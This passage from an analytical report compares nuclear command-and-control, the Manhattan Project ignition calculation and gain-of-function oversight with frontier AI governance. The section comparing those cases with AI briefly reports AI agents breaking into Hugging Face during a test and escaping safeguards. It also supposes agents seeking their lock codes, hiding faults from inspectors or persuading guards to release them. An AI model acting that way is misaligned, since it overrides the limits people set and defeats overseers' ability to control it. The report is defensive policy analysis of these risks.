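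The calculation in LA-602 also could not have produced such a number, because it compares energy losses with energy gains, and a ratio of 1.6 is not a probability. To convert the ratio into a probability, someone would have had to estimate the chance that the physics was wrong, and no such estimate has been found. The limit is therefore poor evidence of how the project made its decision, although writers on AI risk often cite it as a precedent.

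Taken literally, the limit was also less strict than it sounds, because a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945 corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. That probability is also far smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long and largely unchecked argument, the problem that Ord and colleagues' correction for faulty arguments addresses. Salisbury CND reports that Groves set an even stricter rule, forbidding the test unless the risk was zero, which no calculation based on uncertain measurements could have shown.

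### Castle Bravo and the reaction nobody counted

American weapons designers did make a serious mistake of this kind nine years later. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tonnes of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 megatons.

The fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers knew that neutrons would split lithium-6 and produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. They expected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But lithium-7 also produces tritium when a fast enough neutron hits it, and it releases another neutron. As a result, much more of the fuel burned than they had planned.

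Fallout reached inhabited atolls, and American forces took more than two days to evacuate the people of Rongelap, the worst-affected atoll. Fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and one died that September.

If LA-602 had underestimated the energy gains by the same factor of 2.5, its lowest safety factor would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.64, and the fire would have spread in that calculation. But the Bravo designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed the worst wherever they lacked data and also considered reactions involving other nuclei. Their lowest safety factor applied only at a temperature that no bomb of the time could produce in enough air.

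Even so, the Bravo mistake shows that expert agreement is not enough. Bethe told Horgan that in the summer of 1942 the same group at Berkeley thought an atomic bomb might easily ignite liquid deuterium. The group later found that this was very difficult. Its mistake exaggerated the danger to the atmosphere, whereas the 1954 mistake hid a danger. A safety calculation is most useful when its assumptions are so pessimistic that a mistake in either direction would not change the conclusion.

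### The race with Germany

Compton's remark about the Nazis assumed that Germany might build the bomb first. According to Nautilus, he and Oppenheimer felt they had to continue while they tried to measure the risk of ignition. In 1942, however, the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and gave up control of the research.

The Alsos mission, an American intelligence team that searched for German nuclear research behind the advancing Allied armies, entered Strasbourg in November 1944. Its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read papers that the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. The mission kept looking until it found the Germans' unfinished reactor in April 1945, a few weeks before Germany surrendered.

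The project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined because he feared a German bomb, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The bomb came to have other purposes. The United States was still fighting Japan, and President Harry Truman wanted to know whether the weapon worked before he negotiated with Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference. The test took place the day before the conference opened.

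In the earlier example of two rival developers, delay is much easier to justify when the rival is unlikely to release first. The news from Strasbourg weakened the case for speed in the same way. But nobody had decided in advance what evidence about Germany would lead the project to stop or slow down, so the news had no effect on the schedule. An AI developer that cites a rival to justify an early release could avoid this by stating beforehand what news about the rival would change its plans.

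The Soviet Union, an American ally during the war, was the rival that did build a bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom Bethe regarded highly, passed it secrets from the project. *The atomic bomb* describes how Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet programme after Potsdam. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The American project's secrecy had prevented outside physicists from checking the ignition calculation but failed to keep the bomb's design from Stalin.

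Few people had a say in the American decision. Congress funded the project with little idea of what it was for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. In July, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

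The atmosphere did not ignite, as the project's leaders had expected, but the National Security Archive reports that the test exposed 1,100 square miles of New Mexico to radioactive contamination. The army had soldiers ready to evacuate people living nearby but did not warn residents in advance, so they bore the risk of contamination without knowing about the test.

### Always and never

A government with nuclear weapons wants them to always work when its leader orders a launch and never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because a measure that serves one aim often weakens the other. For example, a lock that stops a thief can also keep a crew from carrying out a genuine order, but if the crew can fire without the president, it can also fire against the president's wishes.

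In the 1950s American planners worried more about being unable to use nuclear weapons when needed than about accidental or unauthorized use. A surprise attack on Washington could have killed the president before he gave an order. Between 1957 and 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons during an attack if they could not reach him in time. The government kept these instructions secret for decades.

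Delegating launch authority in advance gave an enemy less reason to attack the capital, but it relied on each commander's judgment. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, that a commander who faced a serious Soviet attack and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative, but Kennedy left the arrangement in place. The risk grew with the number of people who held the authority, just as the risk that someone releases a dangerous AI model grows with the number of developers who can release one.

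The United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, and members of a congressional committee had found some of them very lightly guarded. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for these weapons to prevent unauthorized use. The locks, called permissive action links, prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code held by higher command. Later versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The locks make it hard for a soldier who steals a bomb to detonate it.

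Parts of the armed services did not want the locks, because a lost code or a broken radio link could make a weapon useless. The US Navy kept them off its submarine missiles for decades. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. If Blair was right, missile crews could open the lock without the president's authorization. An AI developer that lets a customer set an agent's permissions takes the same risk that the customer will make the safeguard ineffective.

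The Soviet Union dealt with the fear of a surprise attack by a different method. Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985, could order a retaliatory launch after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Western writers often describe it as a doomsday machine that would fire by itself. Former Soviet officers have described a process with several steps:

1. During a crisis, the leadership switches the system on.
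2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation and earth tremors.
3. The system checks whether it can still communicate with the military command.
4. If it detects explosions and has lost contact, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers can fire command rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles.

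According to these accounts, Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter may have made a mistaken war less likely, since leaders who knew that retaliation was certain could wait when a warning was unclear. But much about the system is still secret, so outsiders can't confirm how much its officers would decide. Its existence was also secret during the Cold War, so it couldn't deter an enemy that didn't know about it.

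### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live system at the North American air defence command, and its computers showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked directly with the warning satellites and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and called off the alarm within minutes.

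On June 3, 1980, a failed computer chip worth less than a dollar made displays show Soviet missiles again. The number kept changing, from two to hundreds and back. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and that the sensors still showed no launches.

The third alarm came on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch and then four more. Relations were especially tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles and partly because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.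 Petrov could not have launched missiles himself, but a report of an attack would have left his superiors only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

A calculation shows why scepticism was reasonable. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a severe crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, an alarm from the same system has an even chance of being real. The officers in 1979 and 1980 therefore had better reason to wait than officers would have had at the height of the Cuban missile crisis.

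A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If it also never misses an attack, any alarm it does not confirm must be false, however tense the crisis. Real sensors do miss things, but the officers in all three cases relied on a similar check. In 1979, a machine programmed to launch whenever the display showed an attack would have started a war, while one that first checked a separate sensor would not have. The independent check was therefore at least as important as the person who made it.

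Petrov considered what a sensible enemy would do, which would have been hard to write into a rule. He later admitted that he had been far from certain. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and a system that depends on which officer is on duty is not very safe. The record is also biased, because people can study only the false alarms that did not end in nuclear war.

### The 2024 statement on human control

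On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024), the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also agreed on a prudent approach to military AI. An official Chinese summary included the point about nuclear weapons. The two countries had never made such a statement before, though it wasn't clear whether further talks would follow.

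The promise covers the decision to use the weapons, but not the information behind it. A government could have an AI system combine satellite and radar data, conclude that an attack was 97% likely and recommend a response, and still keep the promise as long as a person gave the order. A president with six minutes to decide and no access to the separate sensor readings would have less basis for doubt than the officers of 1979 had. The US government's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as to carrying it out.

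Attempts to bring in more countries have had little success. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which called for human control of nuclear command systems, but no nuclear-armed state supported it, according to Pravda.ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*. Pravda.ru is a weak source, though its account fits Russia's caution since then. Before a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, the United States, China and Russia discussed a joint commitment to human control. Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that Russia had not publicly joined the American and Chinese understanding. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* reported that Russia saw formal restrictions as a possible limit on its freedom of action.

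The three presidents met on November 19 and issued a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. The terms listed in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) do not include the commitment on AI. Vladimir Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

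Trump and Xi also met separately that day. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control at all times. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that the United States had yet to publish its own account.

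These statements cover more kinds of military action than the 2024 promise, but they are vaguer. "Involved" could describe an officer who approves every strike or one who turns on a system in the morning. None of the accounts mentions a way to check compliance. Checking would be difficult in any case, because a satellite can count missile silos but can't see what software a command centre runs. Ilaria Mazzocco of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, said in WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says* that trust is very low and that neither country has much incentive to restrict itself if it doubts that the other will do the same.

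The 2024 statement therefore remains a political promise without a treaty, a definition of human control or any inspections. It may still be useful, because both governments give up little by keeping it. Neither gains much from letting a machine start a nuclear war, and each benefits if the other keeps a person in charge.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI developers work in secrecy, as the Manhattan Project did. In both cases, the people who best understand the danger work for the organisation that wants to go ahead, and outsiders see the evidence late or not at all. Wijk and colleagues examined the Hugging Face intrusion only after it happened, using transcripts that OpenAI selected. Physicists outside the Manhattan Project did not have even this much access before Trinity. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would be an improvement, provided they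 can report their findings to someone with the power to stop a release.

In both cases, only a few people decide. In 1945 they were a president, a general and a few scientists. Today a chief executive and a few officials can decide whether millions of people get access to a new model, and they too act on uncertain beliefs about a rival, as Compton did about Germany.

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, while an AI agent can damage a computer network in seconds. A defender who waits for a person's approval may lose, so commanders will want to give approval in advance, as Eisenhower did. The false alarms suggest that they should first make sure the automated system has a second source of information and that someone can stop it.

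The comparison is weaker for control, because a bomb has no goals and can't try to get around its safeguards. Permissive action links have to stop thieves and disobedient soldiers. The safeguards on an AI agent may also have to stop the agent itself, which might look for the code to its lock, hide a fault during an inspection or persuade a guard to let it out. OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop an agent in July 2026. A government that copied nuclear locks for a highly autonomous system would have to keep the codes, and any means of obtaining them, out of the system's reach.

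Ownership also differs, since governments own all nuclear weapons, while companies usually own AI models. Banks and hospitals have no use for a nuclear weapon, so officials can restrict access without depriving civilian customers of anything. But the same AI model may serve an armed force and thousands of businesses, so controls as strict as those on warheads would take the flaw-finding agent away from the bank as well.

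The physicists of 1942 could analyze the feared disaster by comparing energy gains with energy losses, assuming the worst value for each unknown quantity and checking whether the fire would go out. Nobody has an equivalent equation for whether an AI agent will pursue a competing goal, and nobody knows what worst value to assume for its abilities. The physicists could also work out their answer on paper before anyone exploded a bomb, whereas AI developers have to run a model to learn what it does. Running one has risks even in testing, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

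## Research on dangerous viruses: moratoria and formal risk-benefit analysis

An equation reassured the physicists of the Manhattan Project, but biologists who alter viruses cannot calculate from first principles whether a laboratory worker will catch an altered virus and spread it. They do have records of past accidents, and they have several times stopped risky work while they decided whether to continue. Knowledge that helps a company design a vaccine could also help an armed force or a terrorist design a weapon.

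### The recombinant DNA pause of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They called the product recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Other scientists warned Berg that the bacterium might escape and infect people, and he put off the experiment.

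In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and those that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. No government had ordered the pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it. Only a few laboratories could do such work, and many of their leaders knew one another.

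About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most experiments could resume, with stricter precautions for more dangerous work, and that a few should still wait. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, based its guidelines of June 1976 on these principles.

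NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Tests had shown that tumour-virus DNA carried by bacteria was far less infectious than the virus itself. Specialists in gut bacteria had concluded that the weakened strain was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and several years of work had produced no known illness. The pause had option value because scientists used the time to learn about the danger and then changed the rules.

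The organisers of the Asilomar conference left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the techniques discussed there, so the agreement did nothing about the most dangerous users.

### Two papers on bird flu

The H5N1 bird-flu virus rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. It did not pass easily from person to person. That year Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately reported altered viruses that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that Fouchier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Work that gives a microbe a new or stronger ability is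 called gain-of-function research. Its supporters said that health officials could watch for the same genetic changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. In December 2011 it advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its chair said that the likely harm from publishing them seemed greater than the benefit, but that people with a legitimate need should still receive them. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, nobody had previously withheld results from publicly funded work over dual-use risks after they were submitted to a journal.

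The board reversed its advice in March 2012 after reading revised papers and hearing new evidence that the findings could help officials recognise dangerous strains. The revisions made clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died of Fouchier's virus. Officials had also found no workable way to share details withheld from the papers with only those who needed them. The board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared within three months, and their methods could not then be withdrawn, which is also true of AI model weights once they are published.

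The board could only advise, but the US government had more influence because it funded the research. Both studies were subcontracts under an NIH award, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, even though Fouchier worked in the Netherlands. NIH could have required a security review before paying for the work. By the time the board saw the papers, the viruses already existed, and the remaining decision was who would learn how to make them.

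In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to stop, for 60 days, any work that would make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They extended the pause until it had lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how three leading flu researchers called for work to restart because some countries had met the conditions for resuming and others were close. The same 39 researchers who had begun the pause, joined by one more, declared it over. They understood the science well, but they also needed the work to resume for their careers.

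### The funding pause of 2014

On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Accidents at government laboratories had prompted the decision, according to the National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015). That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax. It had also shipped a sample of mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. Staff on the NIH campus had found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they made it harder to argue that the best laboratories avoided basic mistakes.

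The pause affected 21 projects at first. NIH later let ten continue, and the other 11 had to wait until the end of 2017.

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, was a leading critic of the research. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) appealed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, an experiment that endangers human life is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risk and no safer method could provide them. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes Lipsitch as asking what benefit the risky experiments would add to that of safer ones. If a safer study of flu viruses would provide most of the help with vaccines, only the remaining benefit counts in favour of the dangerous study.

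### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

In December 2014, Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby published a risk estimate in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. Fouchier (2015) answered a month later in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Both sides multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection spreads around the world.

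Lipsitch and Inglesby started with US laboratories that handled dangerous microbes at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. These laboratories had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In epidemic models, one infection with a transmissible flu virus had a 5% to 60% chance of causing global spread, since many outbreaks die out by luck after a few cases. Multiplying the figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each laboratory-year.

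They then assumed that the virus would infect about a quarter to two-fifths of the world's population and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The upper figure is 700 times the lower one, even though the same analysts produced both.

Fouchier concluded that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

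| Input | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories considered | US laboratories at biosafety level 3 | His own in Rotterdam |
| Past infections counted | All four | Only those with viruses, of which there were none |
| Extra precautions | No reduction beyond the average record | Large reductions for special equipment, training and vaccination |
| Chance that an infection spreads worldwide | 5% to 60% | Much lower, because the laboratory would isolate and treat the worker |
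| Share of infected people who die | 1% to 60% | Probably low, since ferrets infected through the air survived |
| Resulting chance of a pandemic | Once in 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years | Less than once in 33 billion years |

The two estimates of the chance of a pandemic differ by a factor of between 3 million and 33 million. The choice of which infections to count explains little of this difference. If there were no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the true rate could be as high as 0.15% per laboratory per year at the 95% confidence limit. Many of those laboratories also did not work with viruses, and the record covers only the United States. In 2003 and 2004, the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing, and the Beijing infections spread to other people and killed one.

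Almost all of the gap therefore comes from the precautions. Six precautions that each reduce a risk tenfold together reduce it a millionfold, but only if they fail independently. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure will neither go into isolation nor take antiviral drugs early, so those two precautions can fail together. Fouchier had good reason to think his laboratory was safer than average, but the existing records could not show that it was millions of times safer.

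Ord and colleagues' correction for faulty arguments greatly raises Fouchier's estimate of the risk. Suppose his argument has a 99% chance of being right, and the lowest estimate from Lipsitch and Inglesby applies if he is wrong. The chance of a pandemic is then about one in a million a year, about 33,000 times his figure, and the expected toll is about 20 deaths a year.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate has weaknesses too. The four infections involved bacteria or fungi, some of which infect people at very low doses, so they are an uncertain guide to flu. The highest figure also assumes that an altered virus would spread like ordinary flu and kill as large a share of the people it infects as wild H5N1 does, but nobody knows whether a virus can do both.

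The two sides were partly answering different questions. Fouchier considered one well-equipped laboratory, but a funder that permits this kind of work has to consider every laboratory that might do it. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten laboratories working for ten years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting a pandemic. Similarly, an AI developer's safety record is a poor guide to what happens when many customers run the same model.

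### What Gryphon could measure

NIH gave Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consultancy, a $1.1 million contract to analyse the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research, as CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported when the results came out in December 2015. Casagrande (2016), who led the eight-month project, described its three parts in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified the risk of theft or deliberate misuse, and assessed the benefits separately. It asked how much more dangerous research on altered influenza viruses and coronaviruses was than research on natural strains.

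Epidemiologists have measured how flu spreads and how many people are immune, so Gryphon could model what would happen after an infected worker left the laboratory. It could not establish how often an infected worker would leave, because it found the data on human error in biological laboratories too poor to predict the absolute number of infections.

Gryphon's answers were therefore relative, so they could not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier. Suppose an alteration makes a laboratory pandemic ten times as likely. If the natural strain's risk is one in 10 billion a year, the altered strain's risk is one in a billion, which most people would accept in return for a useful vaccine. But if the natural strain's risk is one in 10,000, the altered strain's risk is one in 1,000, which is hard to justify for almost any experiment.

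Deliberate misuse was even harder to estimate, because there had been too few attacks to show reliably how many people would try to steal a virus or how many would succeed. Gryphon could still compare how much damage different strains would do if misused. As the NSABB had asked, the analysis also compared the benefits of gain-of-function work with those of other ways to reach the same goal. It described these benefits in words rather than numbers, so nobody could subtract the risks from them.

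The NSABB's working group received the results in November 2015. When the full board discussed them, Inglesby and Fouchier both sat on the panel, according to NIH's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies*. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function research was dangerous enough to need extra review, and it recommended that officials judge those projects case by case. Gryphon's comparison helped identify that share. The board did not set a risk threshold, which nobody could have applied without absolute probabilities.

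The government ended the funding pause in December 2017. By then it had a new review procedure, but still no reliable estimates of accident rates. The 1974 pause had led to experiments that measured the danger, while most of the work during the later pause was analysis of existing data.

### A review that saw few projects

Under the 2017 framework, funding agencies had to refer certain proposals to a committee of the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, a proposal qualified only if the microbe was likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, was likely to cause serious illness or death, and was dangerous because of an enhancement. Natural strains did not count, however dangerous.

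By the usual count, the committee reviewed only three projects in the framework's first five years. Few proposals may have been dangerous enough, but NIH also had some reason to read the definition narrowly, because it both decided which proposals to send and wanted to fund good research. For example, NIH concluded that coronavirus research it funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not meet the definition, so the committee never reviewed it. NIH has said that the viruses in that research were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. People still disagree about whether NIH should have sent the work to the committee.

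Outsiders could not check these decisions because the reviews were confidential. In 2018 the department approved projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier, and the public learned of the approvals from the journal *Science* in 2019. In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* (2020), Inglesby and Lipsitch called for the government to publish its reviews in advance and have senior officials sign each approval.

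Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid when few people understand a field. Virologists can spot a hidden danger in a proposal, but they may depend on the same funder as the applicant or hope to do similar work. Outsiders have less at stake but may miss the danger. NIH funded the research, decided which proposals to refer for further review and paid Gryphon Scientific for the risk-benefit analysis, so even a fair decision could look biased. Publishing the reviewers' names and reasons would at least let others judge whether a decision was fair.

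### The American rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a stricter policy, to take effect in May 2025. It covered more viruses, bacteria, fungi and toxins, including some that threaten crops and livestock, according to SEJ's digest of press coverage, *U.S. Tightens Rules on Risky Virus Research*. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy.

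Two days later NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for such work, according to Reason (2025). In June it told researchers how it was ending or suspending existing projects (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the government suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so these projects were unlikely to start a sudden pandemic.

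*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent if the work has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include easier spread, resistance to treatment and the re-creation of an extinct microbe. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

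A ban by category spares officials from choosing between Fouchier's probability estimate and Lipsitch's, but they still have to decide which experiments belong in the category. The policy forbids work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome and allows funding, after review, for work that "could potentially" produce one, but it gives no number for either phrase. It excludes outcomes that experts consider technically possible but highly unlikely, so an experiment with a very small chance of creating a pandemic virus might escape review. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh benefits such as new medical treatments against the harm, which brings back part of the calculation that the ban seemed to avoid.

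Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter rules, said officials could apply the new ones anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thought the policy was meant to discourage all infectious-disease research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that stopping some of the listed research would weaken the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson welcomed the policy and expected it to rule out experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*).

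To address the shortage of referrals, the policy requires researchers to state in writing whether a proposal might qualify. A single independent body reviews the doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements. Its members must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish an annual report. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and it can only make recommendations to them. Oversight outside the funding department would require an act of Congress, as Reason noted. Work that officials consider critical to national security can be reviewed within 30 days instead of the usual 90, so a project with military value may get less scrutiny than an ordinary medical one.

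By late November 2026 the rules were still incomplete. One part of the policy gave agencies until November 17 (120 days) to issue guidance, and another gave them until January (180 days). Harvard Medical School's running list of rule changes, *Immediate*, included no guidance from NIH, and the projects NIH had suspended remained paused. A tuberculosis researcher who stopped work in 2025 had therefore gone more than a year without learning whether the ban applied.

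### Work without federal money

A university that breaks the 2026 policy can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future life-science grants. The penalties also apply to research the government doesn't fund, because a university with federal grants must evaluate all its life-science projects and report any dangerous ones that have other sponsors.

A company with no federal grants receives only a strong recommendation to adopt similar oversight and a warning that not doing so may affect its chances of federal money later. The policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would require new legislation. This gap already existed in 2022, when the NSABB was reconsidering the rules. One of its members, the biomedical engineer Karmella Haynes, said then that a policy covering everyone would be ideal but that enforcing it was beyond the board's task (Genetic Literacy Project's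 *COVID research transparency* (2022)).

Frontier AI developers resemble that company more than the university. Private investors and customers pay for most of their work, so a government that wants to stop a training run has to use contracts, export controls or new laws rather than withhold a grant. The virus policy also leaves out purely computational research, except when it involves countries or organisations that the government considers a threat. So using an AI model to design a dangerous virus would fall outside the ban until someone planned to make the virus with federal money.

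A separate reform could supply some of the accident rates that Gryphon lacked. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing its nearly 50-year-old guidelines on recombinant DNA (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The draft would require laboratories to report confirmed or possible infections, and any incident at the two highest containment levels, whether the microbes are natural or genetically altered. But the rules would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, according to its summary of the changes (NIH 2026), so accidents at many private laboratories would remain uncounted.

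## How the US military approves autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense approves its own autonomous weapons. Since 2012 it has used Directive 3000.09 to decide which ones it may develop and put into service. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original policy, called the January 2023 revision its first major update. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision.

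The directive binds the department's staff but is not a law, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It was not meant only to slow autonomy down. In summer 2012, a few months before the first version, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, urged the department to use autonomy more aggressively, as the Federation of American Scientists noted at the time.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

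The Department of Defense's revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon meets this definition even if a person is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

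The difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is who picks the target. If an operator marks one tank on a screen and a drone steers itself into that tank, the drone is semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its software. If the operator sends the drone to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the drone is autonomous. The directive treats a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank.

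With both kinds of weapon, the people in charge must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive does not define "appropriate", which lets the department require less human involvement when a ship is defending itself against missiles than when a drone is flying over a city. An officer who sends the drone into the valley for two hours has judged the place, the time and the kind of target, but never sees the tank that the drone hits. The directive does not settle whether that is enough judgment. Many campaigners want "meaningful human control" instead, which they intend as a stricter test.

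In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official says that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. This contradicts the definition of an autonomous weapon, at least if "in the loop" means that a person must start each attack. A person has to activate the weapon, but it can then attack several targets without further human approval.

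The directive also excludes much of the military's AI, including autonomous cyber capabilities, so an armed force could use the flaw-finding agent to shut down a power grid without any of the reviews that an armed drone might need. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies govern cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add them to the directive.

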